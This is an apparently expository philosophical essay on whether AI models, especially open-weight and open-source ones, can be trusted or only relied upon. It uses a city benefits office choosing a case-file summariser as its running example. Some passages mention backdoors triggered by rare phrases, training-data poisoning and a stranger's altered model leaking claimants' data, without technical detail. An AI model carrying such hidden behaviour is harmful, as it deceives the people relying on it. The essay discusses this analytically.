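# Trust, trustworthiness and open AI models

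## What trust, trustworthiness and openness mean

Trust is an attitude that a person takes towards someone or something, and trustworthiness is whatever makes that attitude deserved. Philosophers have mostly written about both in connection with people, such as doctors, friends, strangers and officials. People now use the same words in arguments about artificial intelligence, especially about whether developers should publish their models. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) starts his timeline of published models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Since then many companies, a lot of them Chinese, have released language models that anyone can download, run and alter, while others keep their models on their own machines and sell access. Supporters of publication often say that it makes AI more trustworthy. Whether they are right depends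 a good deal on what they mean by "trustworthy" and on what the developer has published.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Reliance is the simplest of the ideas involved. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry adopts, a person relies on something happening when she plans on it happening and arranges her affairs accordingly. She can do this without being certain, as when someone who doubts an old alarm clock sets it anyway and goes to sleep. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, such as an expectation of goodwill, but they disagree about what else it requires.

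Trustworthiness is a property, or a set of properties, of the person being trusted. At a minimum, it includes being competent and willing to do the thing in question. People rarely trust each other with everything. The political theorist Russell Hardin's formula is that A trusts B to do X. As Durán and Pozzi (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a patient may trust her doctor to prescribe medicine and have no view about letting the doctor repair her car. Judging whether a model is trustworthy therefore requires specifying what the model is supposed to do, and for whom.

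Trust is one party's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the other, so either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi's example is Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, but they would have changed their minds had they known she had never been to medical school. People can also fail to trust someone who is trustworthy, sometimes for a trivial reason. In an example from the University of Nottingham, two friends fall out over something petty, and one stops trusting the other, who is as trustworthy as before. Prejudice has the same effect on a larger scale, when people discount what someone tells them because of her sex, race or class.

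The claim that Alemi's patients had good reason to trust her can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which is rational given the person's evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is trustworthy. A patient who saw a psychiatrist with a job, a title and a consulting room may well have been justified in trusting her, but that trust was not well-grounded. Conversely, a patient who picks a name at random from a directory and happens on an excellent doctor has well-grounded trust only by luck. Warranted trust, in the sense that matters for deciding whether to use a model, has to avoid both failures. The person trusts the other party because that party is trustworthy, and would not have done so otherwise.

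In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill sets a similar aim for public life. She argues that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, and that misplaced trust mainly benefits swindlers. Her examples are the investors, some of them professionals, who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed their children to a greater danger than the one they feared. A campaign to raise the general level of trust would have helped the parents but hurt the investors, who already trusted too much. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life."

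O'Neill is equally critical of measuring trust and treating the result as information about trustworthiness. A British poll in 2007 found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. The poll measured attitudes to whole professions, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a particular doctor or journalist. O'Neill notes that someone with a low opinion of bank managers can sensibly have a high opinion of their own. Other people's trust is also poor evidence of trustworthiness, and she rejects the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. Evidence of trustworthiness is harder to get than evidence of trust, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness for their deceptions to work.

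In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill observed that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that they can do without it where they have proof. Such proof is possible for software, at least in principle. If someone could prove that a model would never drop a relevant fact from a summary, its users would not need to trust it on that point. Nobody choosing a language model today has that kind of proof, so they need to find evidence that is good enough.

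### What developers release

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. The developer sets them through training, in which the model repeatedly processes text and a program makes small changes to the weights until the outputs improve. The trained weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone with a copy, suitable hardware and the software to run it has a working model, and can change its behaviour by changing the weights.

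An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer has released anything else. Some need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable ones. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

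Open-source AI, as defined in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), requires the developer to release the training code as well as the weights, along with either the training data or a detailed account of how it was put together. The terms must let people use, study, modify and share the result without asking permission. The extra material lets outsiders study things they couldn't study with the finished weights alone. For example, researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model retain or lose it as training went on. Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which the company has published much of the data but not all of it.

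A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are familiar examples. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

These arrangements give people different views of a model. Someone with black-box access sees only the inputs and outputs. Someone with white-box access, which anyone can get by downloading an open-weight model, also sees the weights and the activity inside the model as it works. The name "white box" is slightly misleading, because people can see inside a model without understanding it. Durán and Pozzi argue that no person or team could stop a deep neural network (the kind of program a language model is) partway through its work and fully explain its state, let alone work out the next step. People can still investigate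 one property of a network at a time without understanding the whole network.

### Two claims about openness

The argument that openness makes AI trustworthy begins with a criticism of AI controlled by companies. *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that people treat search engines, shops and social networks as their agents, when these services work for the companies that own them: "We trust them, but they are not trustworthy." He expects AI to make this worse, because people talk to it as they would to a person and tell it more. A chatbot may recommend a hotel on its merits or because its owner earns a commission, and the user cannot tell which. Outsiders also cannot find out how the company trained the model, what hidden instructions it has added or which biases it has put in on purpose. *Trust Issues in AI*, a December 2024 essay by Schneier and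 Sanders, focuses on who decides, arguing that a few firms choose the data, the values and the permitted answers in secret and for their own benefit.

Publication is supposed to end that secrecy. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose signatories include Schneier and the leaders of Mozilla, holds that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that experience has shown this repeatedly. The usual precedent is open-source software, where strangers read the code and report its flaws, and the AI Alliance's *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI* page makes this comparison directly. More recently, 32 companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, signed a letter published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*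 (2026), the letter argues that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Openness also gives users more control, because a downloaded copy stays as it is until its holder changes it. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares the provider of a closed system to a landlord who can change the terms at any time.

There is a serious case that, other things being equal, a model anyone can inspect and change deserves more trust than one only its maker can see. Publishing a model makes it harder for the developer to hide a fault in it. Far more people can look for faults, including people the developer would never have hired or invited. And a user who learns of a fault can correct her own copy without waiting for a company that may prefer not to fix it.

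The advocates do not all mean the same thing by openness, however. The July 2026 letter argues for open weights, but Schneier and Sanders say there is "virtually nothing open" about Meta's Llama models, whose weights are downloadable, because Meta has not disclosed the training data and restricts what people may do with the models. They think models like BLOOM and SEA-LION may be more trustworthy. A research collaboration built BLOOM with freely licensed data and code on public computers, and Singapore's government built SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Their argument depends largely on the builders' incentives, which downloading a model does not reveal. The advocates are also more confident than their evidence justifies. Mozilla's statement appeals to experience without citing a case, and many of the companies behind the letter have a commercial stake in the outcome. That doesn't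 make them wrong, but their statements mostly describe what scrutiny could achieve and include little about what it has found in any given model.

The opposing view is that access alone shows little about a model. People can hold this view without favouring secrecy. Even if anyone may examine the weights, it can be unclear who has done so, what they were looking for and whether they could have recognised it. The weights are numbers, and the Open Source Initiative, which promotes openness, says that a person without the code and training information cannot fully inspect a model to verify its output. Even the training data may not be enough. Schneier calls transparency "only part of the solution", since an attacker can poison a model (corrupt its training so that it misbehaves) in ways that someone reading the data would miss. Anything specialists do learn must also reach the people who must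 decide whether to trust the model, in a form they can use. O'Neill complains that institutions constantly overestimate the public's ability to base trust on arcane material.

Alemi's case helps show how both claims about openness can be true. Suppose a forged certificate had hung on her consulting-room wall, where every patient could read it. The patients would have been no safer until one of them rang the medical school. But if she had refused to say where she trained, they would have had nobody to ring. Publication can likewise make checking possible while telling a user almost nothing about the result, so it is a mistake to assume that somebody has checked and found no problems just because anyone can check.

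### The benefits office

Suppose a city benefits office wants a model to summarise case files. A file may hold years of letters, payslips and medical reports. The caseworker who decides a claim will read the summary first and, on a busy day, may read little else. The summary must not leave out or make up a fact that bears on the claim, and the claimant's details must not reach people who have no reason to see them. If a summary leaves out a doctor's letter, a claimant may lose money she is owed and never learn why. The office has three options.

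The office could download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The files would stay in the building, and the model would change only when the office changed it. But the model might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, or it might be bad at reading payslips, and the staff may not know how to check for either problem. Mozilla, which wants more organisations to use open models, concedes that most teams lack the expertise and time to assemble a working system from open parts. A badly configured server could leak the files, as a careless supplier could. When a summary is wrong, there may be no one outside the office with a duty to help.

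The office could also pay a hosting company to run the same model. That spares the office the technical work, but its files go to someone else's machines, and it sees only the text that comes back. The host might run a compressed version to save money, add its own instructions or switch to a newer release without telling the office. Anyone can examine the published weights, but the office has little beyond the host's word that those weights are producing its summaries.

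The last option is a closed model reached over the internet, which would probably be the easiest to set up. The office could test the summaries, but neither it nor an expert it chose could examine the weights unless the developer agreed. The developer might raise the price, withdraw the service, or change the model so that summaries that were sound in March omit things in June. The files would again leave the building. The office would at least know which company to complain to, though the contract might require that company to do very little.

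## Deciding whether the question is one of reliance or of trust

The benefits office needs to know what to find out about a model before it looks for evidence. If the model is a tool, like a photocopier, the office has to find out how well it works. If staff can trust it as they trust a colleague, they may also have to ask about motives, either the model's or its makers'. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can be trusted in this way, and their disagreement goes back to an older one about what trust between people adds to reliance.

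### What trust adds to reliance

Katherine Hawley called whatever trust adds to reliance the "extra factor", and the usual test for it comes from Annette Baier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who merely relied on another person can only be disappointed when that person fails her, while someone who trusted can be betrayed. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but not betrayed, whereas a friend who repeats a secret has betrayed the person who confided it.

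In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) use an example from Hawley to explain the two reactions. John brings spare sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably expect that he will bring them tomorrow, and may stop packing lunch. But they aren't entitled to expect it of him, because he has no duty to feed them. If he arrives without sandwiches, they will go hungry but have no right to feel betrayed.

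The test is rough. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, notes that a lecturer who trusts a student to attend an online meeting will feel slightly annoyed but hardly betrayed if the student doesn't turn up. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible, and it would be odd for them to feel betrayed if he did. But the test gives the right answer in clear cases, and anyone who proposes an extra factor that distinguishes trust from reliance should be able to explain why.

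Baier's own proposal was that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. A person who trusts relies on someone to act out of care for her, or for what she has entrusted to him, and feeling betrayed is fitting if that care is missing. Richard Holton replied with the case of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, perhaps more heavily than any of her friends do, but doesn't trust her. So relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust. It may not be necessary either, since people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them. One repair, from Zac Cogley, is that a person who trusts believes the other *owes* her goodwill, which the trickster does not believe.

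Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness by self-interest, rather than by goodwill as Baier had. On his account, trustworthy people treat the interests of the person who trusts them as part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest. The account fits dealings between people who know little about each other, such as a shopkeeper and a regular customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He wants the relationship to continue and serves most of their interests to that end, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

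Holton held that trusting someone means taking a "participant stance" towards her, treating her as a person whom one could resent or thank. The trickster might be annoyed if his victim kept her money, but he could hardly feel betrayed. Karen Jones, in her early work, kept Baier's goodwill and added an expectation that the trusted person will be "favorably moved by the thought" that someone is counting on her. That explains why trust can be unwelcome, since few people mind being thought well of, but they may well mind being counted on. Jones later dropped goodwill, because a notion of it broad enough to cover every case seemed to mean only that the person had some positive motive.

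Hawley proposed that the extra factor is commitment. On this account, to trust someone with a task is to believe that she has committed herself to it and to rely on her to follow through, whatever her motives. The trickster's victim has made no commitment to pay him. To distrust someone is to believe that she has made the commitment but decline to rely on her to meet it. Where there is no commitment, as with John and the sandwiches, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Other accounts cover this third possibility in much less detail, but it matters for models that strangers have altered.

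### The argument that people can only rely on AI

All these accounts were originally about trusting people. Applying them to machines produces a short argument, which *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends at length. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. To trust something, as opposed to merely relying on it, is to expect it to act from goodwill, or to hold it responsible for doing what it ought to do.
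2. An AI system has no goodwill, because it feels nothing, and it is not the kind of thing that anyone can hold responsible.
3. So people can rely on an AI system, but they cannot trust it.

Ryan argues for premise 1 by breaking trust into components. A person who trusts is confident in the other party, believes it competent, is vulnerable to what it does, could be betrayed by it and has some belief about its motives. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet the first three conditions. But Ryan argues that when a computer won't start or a lift is out of order, its user can justly feel no more than disappointment. He discusses an imagined case from Herman Tavani, in which a robot chauffeur will not run a red light although a passenger needs to reach hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down by the robot, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal, since its programming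 left it no alternative.

Some writers define trust as a rational prediction that the other party will perform. Trust in an AI system can easily meet that definition, but Ryan replies that the definition describes reliance. The definition also implies that women trust a sexist employer who behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions.

Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what trust is for. Drawing on work by Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al argues that trust helps people cope with their vulnerability to one another, but only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. The argument does not restrict trust to humans, since animals and institutions could respond in this way, but it does exclude narrow AI systems (those built for limited tasks), which cannot. Al concludes that people should direct their trust to those who can respond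 to it and answer for what they do with it.

On this view, an AI system cannot be trustworthy, or even untrustworthy in the way a swindler is. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reject this argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. They compare the mistake it alleges to attributing colours to numbers, and report that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, described the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense".

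Ryan, like Al, wrote about narrow AI. A model that can summarise a case file, write software and discuss the news is not narrow, so premise 2 needs a new defence. Greater range does not by itself give a system feelings or make it responsible for anything, and Ryan's reasons may well carry over. But developers no longer agree about how to regard their own systems. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) contrast two approaches in *Honesty and Its Limits*. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic discusses the model much as if it were a person. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" whose safety depends on its having no agency.

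Both projects count on honesty to make their systems safe, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think only one of them is entitled to do so. They define an act as honest towards someone insofar as it gives her objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate with her in whatever they are doing together. Because honesty in this sense involves trust, it applies only where it is appropriate to treat the other party as a person. They take no position on whether any AI system could be a person, but they argue that Bengio's team cannot build a system that is nothing but a tool and then base its safety on its honesty. They think the team would do better to talk about the tool's reliability.

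*Honesty and Its Limits* gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that her ex has been ill with glandular fever for a fortnight, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. A case file summary made up of true sentences can mislead a caseworker in the same way if it leaves out the doctor's letter. The paper's view implies that the summary is dishonest only if the system that wrote it is a fit object of trust, and merely incomplete if the system is a tool. The claimant loses the same money in both cases, so the office should test for omissions whether or not a developer describes its model as honest.

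### Which premise the opponents reject

Few opponents of the argument attack premise 2 directly. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, comes closest, arguing that AI systems have derived intentionality, meaning that their states are about things in the world because the people who design and use them have purposes. Georg Starke and colleagues similarly attribute a minimal agency to AI. They compare it to the Berlin key, which helps get a building's residents to lock the door because they cannot remove the key from the lock until they do. But the key cannot owe anyone an explanation, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that agency this thin could support the expectations that come with trust.

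Most of the other opponents dispute premise 1, the claim that trust requires goodwill or responsibility. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that artefacts get obligations from their functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so there are facts about how it should beat, even though a heart has no desires. An artefact's design function comes from what its designer intended. It may also have an etiological function, which comes from its history of use. Knives, for example, still exist partly because people have benefited from cutting things with them. Where the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis program that its designer built to crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour. The program works as designed but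 is still untrustworthy, because people keep diagnostic programs in order to find tumours.

On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees. An AI system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations to perform it, and less trustworthy the further it falls short. How strong the disposition must be for the system to be called trustworthy without qualification depends on the context. For example, the acceptable rate of dropped facts will be lower for the benefits office than for someone summarising restaurant reviews.

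Fei Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, objects that if people could trust AI systems, then AI systems could betray them. Kelp and Simion are willing to accept this. If betrayal differs from disappointment as expecting something *of* someone differs from expecting *that* they will do it, then people can expect *of* a diagnostic program that it find tumours, because that is what it should do. They add that people say they trust their cars, and that a theory on which all these people are mistaken needs to explain why. The point about cars has force, but the reply about betrayal would also apply to a failing heart, which falls short of what a heart should do but gives its owner nobody to resent. Kelp and Simion have shown that machines can meet or miss a standard, but not that this makes betrayal possible. If betrayal is the mark of trust, the standard is one for reliance.

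Philip Nickel tries to keep the moral side of trust without placing it in the machine. Durán and Pozzi illustrate his view with a physician who lets a program estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She gives it discretion, meaning limited authority over something that matters, and expects it to do what it ought to do. If it fails, the blame goes to its designers. Nickel therefore rejects the part of premise 1 that requires the trusted thing to bear the responsibility. Viehoff sees some reason to favour a moderate account of this kind, since it lets people trust a machine while keeping the moral expectations that come with trust. But Viehoff rejects its explanation of feelings of betrayal, because someone who feels betrayed by the engineer who designed her phone was trusting the engineer, not the phone.

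According to Durán and Pozzi, Margit Sutrop holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the people and institutions who develop, deploy and use it. She can therefore accept both premises of the objection above and its conclusion, and rejects only the further idea that trust is irrelevant. Durán and Pozzi counter that systems that learn may do things their makers could not foresee. That seems answerable, because patients trust surgeons to take proper care and own up to mistakes, even though surgeons can't foresee every complication. Sutrop's view faces a more serious problem when nobody knows who made the system.

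Zanotti and colleagues accept premise 1 for trust between people but reject it for trust in AI, which they regard as a separate notion. The two notions share a core, in which the trusted party must be reliable, reliability is not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable. Trust in AI also requires ethically important features, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of it matches or beats doctors in tests but does significantly worse on dark skin, so a good overall score can hide a serious wrong. This is a strong reason to look beyond average accuracy but a weaker reason to bring in trust, because someone could ask for software that is reliable *and* fair.

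Viehoff treats premise 1 as a choice about how to use a word. Other philosophers have offered broader concepts of trust that don't require goodwill from whoever or whatever is trusted. For C. Thi Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will come through. A climber can trust a rope in that sense. Kant's neighbours could also trust Kant in that sense once they had stopped wondering whether he would appear, but this looks wrong as an account of trusting people. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues similarly identify trust in AI with relying on it while no longer monitoring it. Viehoff finds no decisive reason to prefer the narrow concept or the broad one, as long as everyone knows which is in use.

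Ryan's main fear is that people who hear of "trustworthy AI" will attribute human qualities to it and stop holding its makers responsible. Viehoff replies that in a study by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, people who thought they could assess AI in terms of trust were no more likely to give it full moral responsibility. Viehoff also argues that if AI cannot be an object of trust, it cannot be an object of distrust either. People facing a technology that a large company has pressed on them could then only decline to rely on it, and they may not have that choice. Viehoff thinks they need to be able to distrust the technology and to say so. Al and Ryan could answer that people are free to distrust the company. That answer works well for a closed model with a well-known owner, but much less well for a model file that somebody has posted under a nickname.

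### A model that a stranger has altered

Suppose the office finds such a file. It is a derivative, a model made by altering the weights of a released one. According to its download page, it is a well-known open-weight model retrained to summarise official letters. The uploader gives no name or contact details.

On Baier's account, the office would look for someone who cares about claimants. The uploader might be a public-spirited caseworker in another city or a thief, and the file would look the same either way. Hardin would ask whether the uploader has an interest in maintaining a relationship with the office, but they have no relationship. An uploader who had released popular models under the same nickname for years would have a reputation to protect, though they could drop the nickname more easily than a company could drop its name. The case is even worse on Jones's account, because the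 uploader doesn't know the office exists and so can't be moved by the thought that its caseworkers are counting on those summaries. The original developer may not know either, and could then be moved at most by the thought that people in general are using its model, whereas a company that sells the office a service knows who its customer is.

Applying the participant stance gives a mixed result. If the uploader planted a backdoor, the office could properly resent it, because a deliberate trap wrongs its victims. It is harder to say what the office could resent if the retraining had merely made the model worse at reading payslips. On Hawley's account, the answer depends entirely on what the uploader undertook. A statement that the retraining used only official letters is a commitment of a sort, and the office can trust or distrust the uploader to have told the truth. If the page had been blank,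 the office, like John's colleagues, would have had something useful that nobody had promised them.

Simion and Kelp's account has a clear advantage because it lets the office reach a verdict without knowing anything about the uploader. They do not discuss altered models, but their rule for conflicting functions extends easily to such models. If the uploader redesigned the model to pass on claimants' bank details, doing so is now its design function. But people still keep models that summarise because the summaries are useful, and as a summariser this model is untrustworthy, however well it serves the uploader.

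This raises two difficulties. First, whether something counts as trustworthy depends on how its function is described. Kelp and Simion accept that a gang member who promptly carries out a killing on his boss's orders may be a trustworthy gang member, and that a video site's recommendation system can be fully trustworthy at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. A model altered to steal data could likewise be trustworthy as a thief's tool, so the office learns nothing from hearing that a model is trustworthy unless the task is specified, such as summarising case files. Second, on their account a thing should fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions. If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that almost never occurs, a defender of the model could argue that conditions were not normal when the phrase appeared. The office would have to insist that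 any letter a claimant might send counts as normal, including one from someone who knows the phrase.

Only part of Nickel's view still applies to the altered model. The office can give the model discretion and expect it to do what a summariser ought to do, but there is no one to receive the blame that Nickel would direct at the designers. The features that Zanotti and colleagues want raise a similar problem. Retraining may have undone any work the original developer did on fairness, so the office would have to examine the altered model afresh. Viehoff's broad concept at least lets the office distrust the altered model, in the sense of using it while continuing to question what it produces. But Viehoff values distrust partly because designers hear of it and respond, and this designer may do neither.

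If trust in AI is trust in its makers, as Sutrop holds, the office needs to work out who they now are. The developer produced most of what the model can do but had no part in the retraining. The uploader did the retraining and can't be reached. Whoever runs the site distributed the file, perhaps without examining it, and the office's own staff chose and installed it. It is probably a mistake to look for a single maker, because trust is placed in someone for a particular task, and the office can trust different parties for different tasks. It might trust the developer not to have hidden anything in the original weights, and its own technicians to have installed the file they meant to install. It has no good reason to trust the uploader to have changed only what the page says, and the developer's reputation doesn't give it one. A famous developer's name in a derivative's title shows where the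 model came from but doesn't make the developer answerable for the changes.

Song's proposal handles this case fairly well. She argues that trustworthy AI requires reliable technology together with trustworthy people and institutions around it. With the altered model, one of those people is missing, and the office can see which one. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even when everyone in the network means well and every machine works. Their objection is a fair warning for a benefits system and a reason to examine the whole arrangement as well as its parts, but it doesn't refute Song's requirement.

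### What "trustworthy" can still mean

If Ryan is right, the simplest course is to follow his recommendation to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and keep "trust" for people and organisations. In his example, users of the auction site eBay rely on the website and on the program that suggests products. They trust the company to see that nobody swindles them, and it can let them down in a way that the program cannot.

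The replacement is a problem because "reliable" sounds like a matter of track record. Ryan, following O'Neill, says that people judge reliability by past performance. That is sensible for a lift or an alarm clock, because nobody is arranging for it to work well until the day it matters and then fail. A person who alters a model can arrange exactly that. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe a woman called Melanie who repeatedly helps her victim so that she can rob him later. Each kind act, taken alone, gives him some reason to trust her, but as part of her plan it is deceptive and gives him reason for distrust. A thousand accurate summaries from a model with a backdoor have the same defect, because the uploader may have made sure they were accurate so that offices would keep using the model.

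Information about people therefore matters even to someone who thinks a model is only a thing to rely on. The office wants to know who altered the model and why, because the answer affects how much it can infer from the model's good behaviour. It can want this without supposing that the model has goodwill or could betray anyone.

The word "trustworthy" can therefore still apply to a model in a modest sense. A model is trustworthy for a task if its properties make it worth relying on for that task, including under conditions someone might choose to make it fail. Zanotti and colleagues mention that one could treat the word as a metaphor when it describes a machine, which would remove most of the philosophical objection. People and organisations can be trustworthy in the full sense, since they can make commitments and break them. Confusing the two senses causes harm, as when a company cites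 its model's test scores as a reason to trust the company, or cites its own reputation as a reason to rely on a model that a stranger has retrained.

### What the choice changes for the benefits office

The choice of account affects which parties the office looks into. If staff follow Simion and Kelp, they could in principle accept the stranger's derivative, given enough evidence about how it handles case files. If they follow Ryan, Al or Sutrop, they will want to know who is responsible for each part of the arrangement. Good performance cannot make up for the uploader's anonymity, so these accounts favour the developer's original release.

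The distinction between reliance and trust may also favour paying a provider over downloading an open model. A hosting company or the owner of a closed model knows that the office is counting on it and can make commitments to the office in particular, so on Jones's and Hawley's accounts there is more room for trust than when the office downloads a file. Openness can therefore leave less room for trust, contrary to what its supporters suggest, because the office can check the model but may have no relationship with the people who made it. However, a provider that the office can trust can also betray it, and may not deserve any trust.

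The choice also affects what the office tells claimants. If the office says "We trust the model", claimants may think the software is responsible. A claimant didn't choose the model and may not know that it exists, so any trust she has is in the office. Ryan, Al and Sutrop would all want the office to say that it uses the model and is responsible for the summaries.

Much of the office's work stays the same whichever account is right. Durán and Pozzi observe that everyone who defends trust in AI also requires the system to be reliable in some form, and Ryan asks for reliability in place of trust. So the office still has to check the summaries, protect claimants' details and find out whether the model on its machines is the one it examined. It also needs a caseworker or manager responsible for putting things right when a doctor's letter goes missing, because none of these philosophers thinks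 the model can do that.

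## Saying what would make a model trustworthy and what would show it

The office can't check a model until it knows which properties to look for and what would count as evidence of them. Governments and standards bodies have published lists of these properties. Philosophers have argued more about the evidence, especially about whether anyone has to understand how a system works before people rely on it.

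### Three official definitions

In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), an expert group describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety (which includes accuracy), privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary of the guidelines, being lawful, ethical and robust are each necessary, but none is sufficient. So a summariser that never missed a fact would still not qualify as trustworthy if it broke data protection law.

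The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar list in its framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: being "valid and reliable"; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so a high score for summarising news articles would not validate a model for case files. The other characteristics don't make up for a lack of validity or reliability, and NIST's examples of undesirable systems include one that is secure, private and transparent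 but inaccurate, which could easily describe an open-weight model that misread payslips.

The shortest definition is in *Trustworthiness* (2022), an information technology vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiability includes being able to measure a property and demonstrate it with objective evidence. The 15 characteristics listed as examples do not include fairness, which is on both the European and American lists. They do include authenticity, which means that a thing is what it is claimed to be. An office might overlook authenticity until it pays a hosting company for one model and can't tell whether it is getting another.

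The word "verifiable" makes evidence part of the ISO/IEC definition. If a doctor's medical school burned down with all its records, her patients could no longer confirm her training. She would be as good a doctor as before, but less trustworthy by this definition. That makes some sense for buyers, who can't choose a product for qualities that nobody can confirm. The definition also seems to count openness in a model's favor, because more people could verify an open model than a closed one that made exactly the same mistakes. But it doesn't specify who must be able to verify the model, so a developer that tested its own closed model might satisfy it. It is clearer to ask separately whether a model has the right properties and whether anyone can show that it does.

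The reference to expectations is also a weakness. A supplier could meet its customers' expectations by persuading them to expect little, and a claimant who doesn't know the model exists has no expectations of it. The European and American lists avoid this problem because they name properties a system should have whatever people expect.

### Which properties belong to the model

Few of these properties depend on the weights alone. Accuracy comes closest, since two offices that run the same weights with the same settings on the same files should get summaries of about the same quality. Much of what the lists call robustness and fairness is similar, because a model that performs poorly on letters in Polish will do so on anyone's servers.

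Privacy and security depend much more on how the model is installed and run. The same weights can be safe on a well-run office server but expose claimants' details on a careless host's server. Human oversight depends on whether the caseworker has time to read the file that the model summarized, which the developer can't ensure by changing the model.

Accountability belongs mainly to people and organisations. ISO/IEC gives the word two meanings. For a system, it means that someone can trace an action to whatever performed it, which a good log would allow. In governance, it means the obligation of a person or organisation to account for its activities, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results. A model can be part of a system whose actions are traceable, but it can't take on that obligation. The European guidelines also call for adequate redress, and only an organisation can provide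 that to a claimant who has lost money.

Transparency applies to both the model and its developer. The European experts wanted the data, the system and the business model to be transparent. A developer that publishes every weight may still not disclose how it makes money.

For this reason, *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) suggests focusing on making the socio-technical context around AI worthy of trust, rather than just the AI itself. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) also treats trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people play a fundamental part. But *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that the research often emphasised technical precision at the expense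 of social and ethical considerations. The office will therefore probably find a model's test scores much more easily than the name of someone who deals with complaints.

### When acceptable risk counts as trustworthiness

A list of properties doesn't specify how much of each is enough. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) criticises guidelines like the European ones for offering no technique for quantifying trustworthiness. NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. Somebody therefore has to decide how many missing facts are too many, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) objects to how that decision is made under European law.

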